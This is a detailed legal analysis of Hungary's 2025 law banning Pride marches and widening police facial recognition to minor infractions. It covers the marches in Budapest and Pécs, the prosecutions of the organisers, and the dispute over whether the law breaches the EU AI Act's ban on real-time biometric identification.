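# Hungary's 2025 law on facial recognition at Pride marches and the dispute over the EU AI Act

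## The March 2025 law, the facial recognition system and the 2025 marches

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any infraction (*szabálysértés*), an offence less serious than a crime. Attending a banned march became an infraction. Civil liberties groups, members of the European Parliament and lawyers argued that the law broke the European Union's AI Act, which bars police, with narrow exceptions, from using real-time facial recognition in public places.

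### Act III of 2025

Six members of parliament from the governing parties, Fidesz and KDNP, submitted the bill at 8:58 a.m. on 17 March 2025. Parliament adopted it the next day without public debate, according to *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. Under the bill as submitted, *A gyülekezési jogról szóló 2018. évi LV. törvénynek a gyermekek védelmével összefüggő* (Selmeczi, Juhász and colleagues, 2025), the whole law would have taken effect the day after publication. The adopted text delayed the ban, the new infraction and the wider use of facial recognition until 15 April.

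The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act III of 2025* (2025) amends three older laws, on assemblies, infractions and facial recognition. It does not contain the word "Pride". Its central provision is section 13/A of the Assembly Act, which forbids any assembly that breaches the 2021 child protection law or presents the "core element" of content prohibited by that law. The 2021 law barred minors' access to content depicting or promoting homosexuality or gender change, so section 13/A extends a rule about what children may see to what adults may demonstrate about. Hungarian law does not define "core element". According to *Pécs Pride 2025* (2025), a guide for marchers by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Streetlawyer Association, the police in practice treated an assembly as forbidden if anyone under 18 could see it.

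The police, as the assembly authority, must ban an assembly when they have valid grounds to think that it falls under section 13/A. The official English translation misleadingly uses "may prohibit", but the Hungarian verb is *megtiltja*, "prohibits", which also appears in the courts' own summary, birosag.hu's *Változó jogszabályok* (2025).

Organisers commit the infraction if they circumvent the Assembly Act to hold a forbidden assembly. Other people commit it only if they come in response to a call to assemble and take part after police at the scene have expressly told the crowd that the assembly is prohibited. Selmeczi and colleagues presented this warning as a constitutional safeguard, since people who came in good faith could leave and escape liability. The warning also puts a burden of proof on the police, because a photograph of a face in the crowd does not show that the person heard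 it and stayed. The guide for marchers advised that a fine might fail in court without such proof.

Fines run from 6,500 to 200,000 forints (about 500 euros). An on-the-spot fine is normally no more than 65,000 forints, but anyone who signs for one gives up the right to appeal. Unlike with some other infractions, people cannot do community service or serve detention instead of paying, and the state must spend the proceeds on child protection. If a marcher does not pay within thirty days, the tax authority collects the fine from a bank account or wages, as it would a tax debt. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026) explains that, under another section of the infractions act, also new in 2025, an appeal does not stop the collection.

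In April 2025 parliament also amended the constitution to put children's right to moral, physical and spiritual development above every other right except the right to life (law firm CMS, *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*).

A short provision in Act III made the AI Act relevant. It lets courts and infraction authorities, including the police, use facial recognition to identify an unknown suspect in any infraction case. It removes the earlier restriction to infractions punishable by detention, so the change applies to jaywalking as well as marching.

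### How facial recognition widened

The system was almost ten years old by then. The official gazette published the facial recognition act on 27 November 2015 (Magyar Közlöny, *183. szám*, 2015), and the system went into operation on 15 March 2016. Gárdonyi (2020) writes in *Still Image Face Recognition in Hungary*, an article in the Interior Ministry's journal, that its main original purpose for the police was catching criminals, but that it was also meant for tracing missing persons, identifying bodies, checking asylum seekers and supporting the secret services. The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences (NSZKK in Hungarian) has done the analysis since January 2017. Its facial recognition unit began with 16 specialists from fields such as biology, anthropology and criminology, according to NSZKK's *Facial Recognition Analysis*.

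From 1 May 2020 the law also allowed facial recognition in police identity checks. Gárdonyi wrote that the aim was to let officers identify people on the spot and take fewer of them to the station. The system for this was still under development and was separate from the institute's expert work.

In 2024, Hungary extended the use of facial recognition to infractions, but only those punishable by detention. The Interior Ministry included the change in a long bill that also dealt with doctors' notes for schoolchildren and contracts for CT scans. The general reasoning in the Belügyminisztérium's *Előterjesztői indoklás a belügyi ágazati feladatellátást támogató törvények módosításáról* (2024) contains one sentence about it. Infractions connected with demonstrations carry only fines, so the system could not be used to identify protesters for them until Act III removed the limit on 15 April 2025.

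### Two ways of matching a face

Both procedures search the facial image register, a state database of templates, which are numerical descriptions of faces. The templates come from photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, and from any criminal, immigration and asylum records. The register therefore includes anyone with a Hungarian photo document, but not citizens of other EU countries. The institute deletes each photograph after converting it and keeps the template with a connection code that identifies the source database.

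The older procedure, under section 12 of the facial recognition act, relies on experts. An authorised body sends the institute a still image, such as a frame from a security camera, through a closed network. The analysts cannot tell from the request who sent the image or what the case is about. Two analysts, working in separate rooms and unaware of each other's work, load the image into software that lists the most similar faces in the register. They can also compare the image with the original photographs. A face counts as a match only if both analysts independently choose it, and they agree on a joint opinion before they reply. The reply contains only connection codes, which the requesting body must then use to get the person's details from the source database. The institute has eight working days to reply, 24 hours in certain urgent cases, such as a threat to a minor, and three hours in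 some declared crises.

Automatic comparison, under section 12/A, removes the experts. The police use it in infraction cases and identity checks. EDRi reconstructed the steps from the legislation:

1. An officer connects directly to the state system and sends in a still image.
2. The system converts the face into a template and compares it with the register.
3. It returns the connection codes of the five closest matches.
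4. The police decide which of the five may be the suspect, and request the corresponding photographs from the government databases.

The system always returns the five closest matches, however poor the likeness. Suppose police have one usable picture of each of 1,000 marchers and run each picture once. They receive 5,000 candidates. If the five candidates for each picture are different people, at most one can be the marcher, so at least 4,000 of the 5,000 are the wrong person. The number rises if some marchers are not in the register, since all five of their candidates are then wrong. It falls if the register holds several images of the same marcher, which it may, because one person can have an identity card, a passport and a driving licence. If three of the five candidates are images of the marcher, only two are wrong.

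A wrong candidate does not necessarily lead to a wrongful fine, because an officer still has to choose. But the officer makes that choice alone, or with whatever help the police station provides, whereas section 12 requires two trained analysts to agree on it. How often officers choose wrongly is unknown. Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU) and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee described attempts to find out in their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), which the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly received in November 2025. Between March and July, the HCLU had sent information requests to the forensic institute, the police, two ministries and the data protection authority. The bodies that responded refused to disclose the software's brand, accuracy, speed or capacity. Police bodies said they kept no statistics on wrongful identifications.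 When asked how they would handle thousands of demonstrators identified at once, the authorities cited a rule that related cases "may be merged".

Speed matters most for the AI Act, but the official answers also reveal little about it. Asked roughly how long automatic comparison takes from the arrival of the image to the return of the codes, the NSZKK (2025), which had cooperation agreements with 219 bodies entitled to use its services, replied that automatic comparison lay outside its competence. According to the submission to the UN, the Ministry of Energy now operates the technical system. The police must open a procedure before they run a search, but the law does not prescribe how they must open one or how many people it may cover. EDRi inferred that officers could open one on the spot during a march, with a direct connection already in place, but called this an assumption and asked the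 police to confirm it. The inference is plausible because the purpose of the 2020 extension to identity checks was to identify people on the spot. Nothing in the public record shows officers doing so at a demonstration.

Marchers have few lawful ways to avoid the cameras. Covering one's face at an assembly is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and in September 2025 the guide for marchers advised against even medical masks. The police record almost all assemblies. At large ones they use handheld equipment, fixed cameras along the route, vehicles with cameras and drones, and they can also obtain footage from public cameras. Under police instructions from 2016, pictures should show a well-lit face, turned no more than 30 degrees to the side, without a hat or sunglasses. Gárdonyi already considered those requirements obsolete in 2020 because the software could handle much worse pictures.

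### Budapest, 28 June 2025

At first, the police did not use section 13/A against every LGBTQI-themed event. They accepted four demonstrations for 17 May and protected the small rainbow march held that day. On 26 May they banned a larger march planned by the same civil society organisations because, they said, it resembled Pride. The *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline*, kept by ILGA-Europe, a European association of LGBTI groups, records the court dispute that followed. The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court and the only court that reviews police bans on assemblies, overturned the ban on 31 May because the police had no facts to support it. The police then accepted the march a few hours before it was due to start. This was too late for the organisers to hold it responsibly, so they moved it to 28 June. The police treated the new date as a new notification and banned the march again. The Kúria overturned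 that ban too, but the police issued a third, which the court upheld on 20 June, agreeing that a march about transgender issues violated section 13/A.

The city council and the Rainbow Mission Foundation organised Budapest Pride together. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, maintained that the Assembly Act did not apply to municipal events, and when the police banned the event on 19 June, he said their decision had "no value". Nobody asked the Kúria to review the ban, so the court never ruled on his argument.

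The march went ahead on 28 June. ILGA-Europe gives an estimated turnout of 300,000 without a source, and the submission to the UN puts it at several hundred thousand. Afterwards the authorities announced that they would not open infraction procedures against participants. By September, according to the guide for marchers, nobody had received a fine.

### Pécs, 4 October 2025

Pécs, in the south of the country, holds the only annual Pride march outside the capital. Its organiser, Géza Buzás-Hábel, had no city council to protect the event. The march was also meant to commemorate victims of the Holocaust, but the police banned it on 5 September and the Kúria upheld the ban on 14 September. Also on 5 September, the police banned a World Animal Day assembly in Pécs because its organiser had close ties to the Pride organisers. ILGA-Europe reports that an estimated 10,000 people marched on 4 October,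 again without giving a source for the figure.

These marchers faced a greater legal risk than those in Budapest. The supreme court had confirmed the ban on their event, and the announcement about participants after the Budapest march did not cover them. The guide for marchers said that police would "presumably systematically identify" everyone they had a suitable picture of, and that a fine could arrive later by post.

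### Whether the police used facial recognition on marchers

There is no documented case of facial recognition being used to identify a participant in either march. The organisations that represented the organisers and advised the marchers had strong reason to publicise such a case, but they cite none in the November 2025 submission to the UN or in the June 2026 reform proposals, in which the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partners asked parliament to undo the extension. One sentence in the submission could suggest otherwise, because it describes police lawfully using images of peaceful demonstrators to identify them and mentions Budapest Pride and Pécs Pride as examples. But the examples seem to illustrate that the protests were peaceful, and the submission mentions no specific person, fine or search.

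The lack of cases in Budapest fits the authorities' announcement that there would be no infraction procedures, since automatic comparison in an infraction case requires one. There is less evidence about Pécs. Officers may have run searches in either city without taking further action, and outsiders cannot check because of the refusal to release even basic information about the system. The affair did show that the authorities had the legal power to use facial recognition and that the threat of its use was credible. The Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee argue that the threat was enough to do harm, because attendance at Pride can reveal a person's politics or sexual orientation and fear of identification keeps people at home. People still marched in Budapest, but the turnout does not show how many others stayed away.

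### The prosecutions

The state did pursue the organisers, whom it could identify without facial recognition software. Organising a prohibited assembly is a crime under the Hungarian Criminal Code, punishable by up to one year in prison. Investigators named Karácsony as a suspect on 24 July 2025, and in December the police recommended that prosecutors charge him. Buzás-Hábel received his summons as a suspect on 28 October. Within two weeks, media close to the government reported that the police wanted him charged too. The police had not yet notified him or his lawyer. In January 2026 he and four organisations took his case to the European Court of Human Rights.

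Prosecutors charged the mayor on 28 January 2026 and Buzás-Hábel on 9 February. In both cases they proposed a fine by penal order, which a court can impose without a trial. The Pest Central District Court instead suspended the mayor's case on 4 March, and the Pécs District Court suspended Buzás-Hábel's on 9 March. Both courts asked the Constitutional Court whether the provisions behind the charges were clear enough to be law and whether they were compatible with international and EU law. On 4 June 2026 prosecutors announced that they had dropped the charges against both men, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026).

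## Whether the law breaches the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has banned real-time police facial recognition in public places since 2 February 2025, about six weeks before Hungary passed Act III. The AI Act treats retrospective identification, which uses material recorded earlier, far more leniently. Whether Hungary broke the AI Act therefore depends mainly on how quickly its police can identify people in a crowd, and the critics who accused it of a breach had to rely partly on assumptions about that speed.

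### The ban on real-time identification

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Remote biometric identification means using AI to identify people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban applies only if five conditions are all met: there must be a remote identification system, the police must actually use it, it must work in real time, the place must be open to the public and the purpose must be law enforcement. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

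Two of the conditions are easy to establish. Streets are open to the public, and the Commission classes untargeted filming of a large demonstration as "remote" if it is done with body cameras that can identify people.

The Act makes three exceptions. Police may use real-time identification:

- to search for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
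- to find suspects in crimes listed in an annex, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Attending a banned march is punishable only by a fine, and organising one by at most a year in prison, so neither offence qualifies for the Act's exceptions to its ban on live facial recognition by police. The Commission gives a live search for a shoplifter as an example of a forbidden use.

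Even for a listed purpose, such as stopping a terrorist, police may use real-time identification only if their country has passed a law that authorises it and sets detailed rules for it. The country must notify the Commission of that law within 30 days. The police must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get authorisation for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. They may look only for a specifically targeted person, within limits of time and place.

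The ban was already binding when the Budapest march took place, but no authority was yet responsible for monitoring compliance. The Commission considered that people could ask national courts to enforce the ban. Penalties for breaking it began to apply on 2 August 2025, between the Budapest and Pécs marches.

### The rules for retrospective identification

The Act classes retrospective identification as high-risk. Paragraph 10 of *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition, sets special rules for police. When police search for a particular suspect in a criminal investigation, they must request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not search indiscriminately, and every use must relate to a crime, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of a crime or a particular missing person. They must record each use in the police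 file and report on their use every year. They may not rely on the system's output alone to take a decision that harms someone.

Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption would matter a great deal for marchers, because putting a name to an unknown marcher is an initial identification. But a photograph may not supply the necessary facts, because attending is an infraction only for someone who stayed after the police warning.

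Another rule for high-risk systems, in Article 14, would have a greater effect on automatic comparison. Police could not act on an identification until at least two competent people had separately confirmed it, unless EU or national law treated this requirement as disproportionate. Hungary's older procedure already uses two analysts, but automatic comparison does not require a second opinion.

None of these rules applied to the 2025 marches, and they still do not. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems in service by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Hungary's system is already in service, so its police may have until 2030. The postponement does not affect the ban in Article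 5.

### The critics' case

The fullest argument against Hungary is the joint analysis that EDRi published with the HCLU, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). It starts from the Act's definition of real-time identification in Article 3(42), under which capture, comparison and identification all happen "without a significant delay". The definition includes "limited short delays", so police cannot avoid the ban by pausing briefly between steps. Recital 17, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also includes "near-live" material.

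The four organisations then argue that automatic comparison fits this definition, because an officer can send a picture taken moments earlier straight to the state system. They look at the whole process, from taking the picture to identifying the person, and conclude that a system that handles still images one at a time can do the same job as one that scans live video. They also point out that the Hungarian law does not make the police wait until a demonstration is over. Finally, they appeal to the purpose of the ban. According to recital 32, real-time identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling, and the organisations expected the Hungarian law to have this effect on Pride.

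Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, had steered the Act through the parliament. In March 2025 he said that police could not use biometric cameras on peaceful protesters unless they were linked to serious crimes, according to Zsiros's *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*. Tamás Lattmann, a Hungarian expert on EU law, agreed that the law violated the Act and wrote that the Act forbade such tools except for the crimes it listed. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act on Benifei's behalf, also thought that police could no longer use facial recognition for operations of this kind, according to heise online's *Pride parades*.

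Benifei and Lattmann described the ban more broadly than its text allows. Article 5 protects peaceful protesters only from real-time facial recognition. Legal commentators had recognized this limit well before Hungary's law existed, and Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (2024) explained it. The joint analysis is stronger because it accepts the limit and argues that facial recognition under Hungary's law counts as real-time.

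### Five minutes or the next day

The Act does not specify how long a "significant delay" is. The European Commission proposes judging each case separately, but paragraph 310 of its guidelines gives a rule of thumb that a delay is significant, at the latest, once the person has probably left the place where the police captured the image.

Suppose an officer photographs a marcher at 3 p.m., sends the picture in immediately, and picks the marcher out of the five candidates at 3.05. The marcher is probably still marching, so this looks like real-time identification. The Commission says that a similar case, in which police secretly photograph someone with a phone and immediately search a database, may fall under the ban, depending on the circumstances. Using a still image therefore does not in itself exempt the police from the ban.

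The rule of thumb is harder to apply to a march, because the marchers move. By analogy with the Commission's concert example, the relevant place is the march as a whole. In that example, police film the audience arriving and search the footage for an offender after the concert has ended, which the Commission calls retrospective. If "the place" meant only the street corner where the officer took the picture, a marcher walking at three kilometres an hour would be 250 metres past it by 3.05, and the ban would be almost useless for marches. That reading also fits badly with the concert example and with the Commission's explanation that real-time systems let police track people's movements.

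If the officer runs the same search the next day, the identification is retrospective. The critics cannot rely on the clause about short delays, since a day is not a short delay. The identification is probably also retrospective if the system returns its five candidates during the march but nobody looks at them until the following morning, because the definition of real-time identification requires all three steps to happen without significant delay.

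The guidelines include an example close to the Hungarian case. Police want to identify someone who organised a street protest without notifying the authorities, which is a criminal offence in the imagined country. They extract images from street cameras and compare them with photographs from social media. The Commission says the AI Act does not prohibit this, although in a footnote it questions whether it would be lawful under data protection rules.

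Police are also more likely to enforce the Hungarian law with retrospective identification, because they do not need a marcher's name during the march to send a fine by post. Real-time identification would be more useful for stopping or following people on the spot. Under *Recital 33*, police need no prior authorisation under the Act to identify someone who refuses or is unable to prove their identity during an identity check, but this exception does not cover scanning a crowd.

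The critics claimed that police could identify marchers within minutes, assuming that officers would have immediate access to the system during a march. They acknowledged that this assumption was unconfirmed and asked the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to establish the facts. A later version of the analysis, *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* by Simon, Iwańska and colleagues, repeats the caveat.

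As the argument spread, groups stated it with less uncertainty. ECNL wrote in its summary, *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025), that the system "clearly fits" the description of real-time identification. Two days before Budapest Pride, the American digital rights group EFF wrote that Hungary planned to use real-time facial recognition at the march, but it cited no evidence of such a plan.

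### Whether permitting a forbidden use is a breach

Article 5(1)(h) bans using a system to identify people in real time, but it does not ban police from owning such a system or companies from selling them one. The Commission gives the example of a city that installs cameras capable of live facial recognition at places of worship, doctors' offices and places popular with LGBT people. Installing the cameras does not breach the ban, but using them to identify people indiscriminately does. On this reasoning, Hungary could pass Act III and connect every police station to the system without breaching Article 5(1)(h) until an officer ran a search in real time.

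The critics have a good reply in Article 5(5), under which national law may authorise real-time identification only within the limits of the three exceptions. The Commission reads this as a restriction on what parliaments may enact, and adds that a law not notified in time may be unenforceable in court. If Hungary had expressly allowed police to scan crowds for people committing infractions, the law itself would be in breach, even if no one had used it.

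The Hungarian law does not expressly permit real-time facial recognition. Critics object that section 12/A of the facial recognition act, which governs automatic comparison, "does not explicitly preclude" real-time use. This is a weaker ground for finding a breach than express permission would be, since many laws granting police powers do not mention what other laws forbid. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state and overrides conflicting national law, so a Hungarian court could read the general power in section 12/A as excluding uses that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits.

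The law's silence about the timing of searches still matters, because the Court of Justice requires laws that interfere with fundamental rights to define their scope clearly and include minimum safeguards. An officer at a march cannot learn from section 12/A that a search within five minutes may be illegal while the same search the next day may not be. This makes the law a poor one by European standards, but it supports an argument about privacy and data protection better than one about Article 5. Section 12/A also gives Hungary no legal basis for real-time searches, even in a murder case, because it lacks the authorisation procedure that Article 5 requires.

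### Whether an infraction is a criminal offence

The Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences and threats to public security, and Hungarian law distinguishes infractions from crimes. If attending a banned march is not a criminal offence in the EU sense, police could arguably scan the crowd in real time without breaking Article 5. EDRi and its partners call this absurd, because people suspected of something trivial would have less protection than people suspected of something serious.

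To decide whether an offence is criminal, the Court of Justice looks at how national law classifies it, the nature of the offence and the nature of the penalty. The national classification alone does not settle the question. Simon and colleagues cite the judgment in case C-439/19, which concerned penalty points for drivers in Latvia. The Court treated the traffic offences as criminal for data protection purposes although Latvian law called them administrative.

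On the first criterion, the critics overstate their case when they argue that Hungary's data protection act treats infraction procedures as criminal procedures. The definition they quote lists the two as separate kinds of law enforcement data processing. The same data protection rules therefore apply to both, but the definition does not make an infraction a crime.

The other two criteria favour them. The fine for attending a banned march is meant to punish and deter. The Act's definition of law enforcement also matches the one in the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police work, whose preamble mentions coercive police measures at demonstrations. Some evidence points the other way, as the European Commission places predictions about administrative offences outside the Act's separate ban on predicting crimes. Article 5 therefore does distinguish between administrative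 and criminal offences, but after the Latvian judgment a punitive fine for taking part in an assembly probably counts as criminal.

The critics add that organising a banned assembly is a crime under Hungarian law, and that a facial recognition search for organisers would also capture everyone else's face. This is correct but matters little in practice, because the police already knew who had organised the marches in Budapest and Pécs.

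Timing and classification together determine which rules apply to a marcher whom the police identify from a picture:

| When police identify the marcher | If the infraction counts as a criminal offence | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| During the march | Article 5 forbids it | The ban does not apply, but the GDPR does |
| The next day | Article 5 allows it; the Law Enforcement Directive applies now and Article 26(10) will apply later | The police rules in Article 26(10) will not apply, but the GDPR does |

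Hungary would still face legal limits under the right-hand column. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as a substantial public interest set out in a proportionate law. The general rules for high-risk systems would also apply in time. To rely on that column, Hungary would have to argue that policing infractions counts as law enforcement under its own data protection act but not under the AI Act. Benifei's claim that facial recognition at Pride would breach both the GDPR and the AI Act also faces a difficulty, because if infractions count as criminal offences, the directive applies to the police search instead of the GDPR.

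### National security

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption depends on the purpose of the use, not on which body carries it out. The Court of Justice describes national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism; road safety, for example, does not qualify.

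Fining people for attending a march is very different from this. Hungary's system also serves both ordinary police work and the secret services, and the Commission maintains that a system with both kinds of purpose falls under the Act. An intelligence agency could still use it for a genuine national security task without complying with the Act, but the police could not rely on that exemption to enforce the Pride ban. According to heise online, Caroli told the news site Euractiv that using facial recognition would violate the Act even if Hungary invoked national security or presented Pride as a terrorist threat. The case law supports her, since the Court has held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security.

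### Glukhin v Russia

No court had interpreted the AI Act's ban when the critics wrote their analysis. The nearest precedent is a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU. *Glukhin v Russia* (2023) concerned a man who travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police identified him from images posted online and later arrested him in the metro. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration, an administrative offence.

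The Court found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It accepted that detecting crime can be a legitimate aim, but considered facial recognition highly intrusive and saw no danger to public order or transport safety that could justify it. Although the Russian police had not admitted using the technology, the Court inferred that they had used it, partly because Russian law did not require them to record its use and there was no other explanation for how they had found him so quickly.

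The case closely resembles Hungary's. Both involve peaceful expression, a minor offence punishable by a fine, and a state that discloses little about its system. Most importantly, the Court objected to retrospective as well as live facial recognition. A search the day after a Pride march would fall outside Article 5 of the AI Act but could still violate the Convention.

However, the judgment concerns the Convention, so it cannot show that Hungary breached the AI Act. It also concerns a man whom the police had identified and arrested. A Hungarian marcher would need at least some evidence of a search, or would have to persuade the Court that the law's mere existence interferes with the right to private life.

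*Glukhin* has an indirect but significant influence on EU law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights must give people at least as much protection as the corresponding rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Law Enforcement Directive allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. The Commission drew on *Glukhin* for its example of a protest organiser facing up to six months in prison, and called it "questionable" whether retrospective facial recognition would be strictly necessary in that case. Strict necessity would be even harder to show for someone who had only attended a march and faced a fine.

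## The Hungarian government's defence and the Commission's response

Hungary's government repeatedly defended the ban on assemblies but gave no known answer to the objection about the AI Act. It could have settled much of the dispute over Article 5 by stating when its police would search for marchers' faces. The European Commission could have formally asked the government about this, but it was still studying the law more than six months after Hungary's parliament passed it.

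### The government's case

Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced the policy in his State of the Nation speech in February 2025, before there was a bill. He told the Pride organisers not to bother preparing that year's parade and gave the protection of children as the reason, according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026). The bill's official reasoning, which Simon and colleagues quote, set out the legal principle that Hungary should allow only assemblies that respect children's right to proper physical, mental and moral development. In April, members of the European Parliament from Orbán's party, Fidesz, answered criticism from the Commission by insisting that children's healthy development must be a priority (Hungary Today, *EU Commissioner Pledges Support for LGBTQ in Hungary, Receives Immediate Answer*, 2025).

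The government's argument for banning Pride marches holds if seeing a march harms a child's development and the constitution ranks that development above freedom of assembly. *Hungary's Pride ban*, a briefing for the European Parliament (De Groot, 2025), explains that the European Court of Human Rights has rejected the premise about harm several times. In *Alekseyev v Russia*, the Court found no scientific evidence that open debate about sexual minorities would adversely affect children. In *Bayev and Others v Russia*, it held that a law against promoting homosexuality to minors did not serve the legitimate aim of protecting morals and was likely to be counterproductive for health and the rights of others. The European Convention on Human Rights binds Hungary regardless of how its constitution ranks rights.

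The government's supporters also argued that the decision belonged to Hungary and its elected parliament. The Kúria gave the clearest legal statement of this view in its ruling of 11 June 2025, which said that making law was the legislature's task and that a court could not decide against the wording of a statute. On 31 May it had declined to refer the dispute to the Court of Justice of the EU because it considered the matter purely internal to Hungary. In the European Parliament on 18 June, Nicolas Bay, a French ally of the Hungarian government, said that public order and the protection of minors were national responsibilities, while Kinga Gál of Fidesz complained of "a campaign of persecution" (Agence Europe's *As Budapest Pride approaches, pro-European MEPs urge Commission to act*).

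This argument has some force for rules on demonstrations, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. It has very little force for facial recognition, which the AI Act and EU data protection law regulate directly.

The police also used the child protection argument against assemblies other than Pride. On 4 July 2025 they banned an assembly to celebrate the rights in the European Convention, the EU Charter and the Hungarian constitution. They argued that a trans speaker and an openly gay organiser were enough to show that it would feature prohibited content, and the Kúria upheld the ban six days later. According to ILGA-Europe, the Budapest police banned a silent, stationary demonstration for International Transgender Day of Visibility in March 2026.

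The government's arguments do not deal with facial recognition. Article 5 has no exception for shielding children from content, and a national parliament cannot override an EU regulation. In March 2025 Euronews asked the Hungarian government to comment on its proposed use of the technology, but Zsiros reports no reply, and no minister is known to have addressed the AI Act since.

The government could plausibly have answered that police would search only recordings, and only after a march had ended. That would have met most of the Article 5 objection. It would also have publicly committed the police to a limit that is not in Hungarian law, and it might have made the threat of identification less frightening.

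### The Commission's statements before Budapest Pride

The Commission reacted within days of the vote. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euractiv that the Commission would not hesitate to take measures to uphold EU law. He also said, as heise online reported, that a breach of the AI Act could be assumed if police used facial recognition live, but that the question was open if they used it afterwards. Data protection law would apply in both cases. A spokesperson made the same distinction to Euronews, and the Commission was to examine whether the AI Act allowed Hungary's plans, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

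Some later accounts made the Commission's position sound firmer than it was. De Groot, citing Euractiv, writes that the Commission condemned the law as violating the AI Act, but Regnier's remarks to Euractiv were conditional. Zsiros reported that the rules for retrospective identification would take effect in August, shortly after the march, but they were not due until August 2026.

On 2 April, Michael McGrath, the commissioner for democracy, justice and the rule of law, told the European Parliament that the 2021 child protection law contained provisions that were unjustified or disproportionate. He promised to keep assessing Hungary in the Commission's annual rule of law report and, like Regnier, said the Commission would not hesitate to act. Later that month, after Hungary amended its constitution, a spokesperson said the Commission needed to analyse the changes and would take legal action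 "if necessary", but gave no timeline (Euronews (2025)).

By late May there were signs that the delay was political as well as legal. László Sebián-Petrovszki, who led an LGBTQ+ group in the Hungarian parliament, said that the equality commissioner, Hadja Lahbib, had told him there seemed to be no political will in the Commission to act against the Pride legislation. Politico published his account, and he then confirmed it to the Hungarian news site Telex (Telex's *European Commission reluctant on Budapest Pride*, 2025). The account is second-hand, but it fits what the Commission did next. On 27 May, 20 member states asked the Commission to use its rule of law powers fully and quickly if Hungary did not revise its measures. Three weeks later McGrath called the Hungarian law a "serious breach" of EU principles, and said in the same debate that the Commission was still analysing its "impact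 under European law".

Facial recognition was central to the appeal that 47 organisations sent to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three commissioners on 24 June, four days before the march. epicenter.works (2025), an Austrian digital rights group, was among the signatories and published the letter. It asked the Commission to:

- open an infringement procedure, the process by which the Commission accuses a member state of breaking EU law, over Article 5 of the AI Act and the Charter
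- request information from Hungary about the use and technical details of its facial recognition system
- ask the Court of Justice for interim measures in the existing case against the 2021 law, on which the Pride ban relied

The letter described the Hungarian amendments as the first known violation of the AI Act's prohibitions. That was premature, since nobody had documented a real-time search, and the signatories acknowledged that freedom of information requests had not produced the relevant facts. They had better grounds for asking the Commission to obtain those facts, as Simon and colleagues had already asked the AI Office to do.

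The signatories complained that an earlier open letter had received no response. According to EFF, the Commission had still not replied two days before the march. That week von der Leyen publicly called on the Hungarian authorities to allow the march and not to punish its organisers or participants. Her appeal had no legal force, and the words De Groot quotes do not mention facial recognition.

### Who could enforce the ban

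The AI Act leaves most enforcement to the member states. By 2 August 2025, each had to appoint a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act. The penalty rules took effect the same day.

Other bodies could act before then, but each had a different task:

| Body | What it could do about police facial recognition | From when |
|---|---|---|
| National AI authority | Investigate a suspected breach of Article 5 and apply national penalties | August 2025 |
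| AI Office | Support and coordinate the national authorities, without supervising any country's police | Before the 2025 marches |
| National data protection authority | Examine any police search of face data, whether live or retrospective | Before the AI Act |
| National courts | Hear challenges to a fine or search, and refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice | February 2025 for Article 5 |
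| European Commission | Question Hungary, open an infringement procedure and take the case to the Court of Justice | February 2025 for Article 5 |

Even after the August date, a breach by the police would not necessarily have led to a fine, because the Act lets each country decide how far it fines its own public bodies. The Commission also did not have to wait for Hungary to appoint a regulator, because its infringement powers come from the EU treaties.

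The AI Office was a natural place for critics to send their questions because it is part of the Commission and specialises in the Act, but it could not inspect a Hungarian police station or order officers to stop a search. A data protection authority could examine the searches more directly, because it could assess whether a search was strictly necessary without first deciding whether a five-minute delay counted as real-time.

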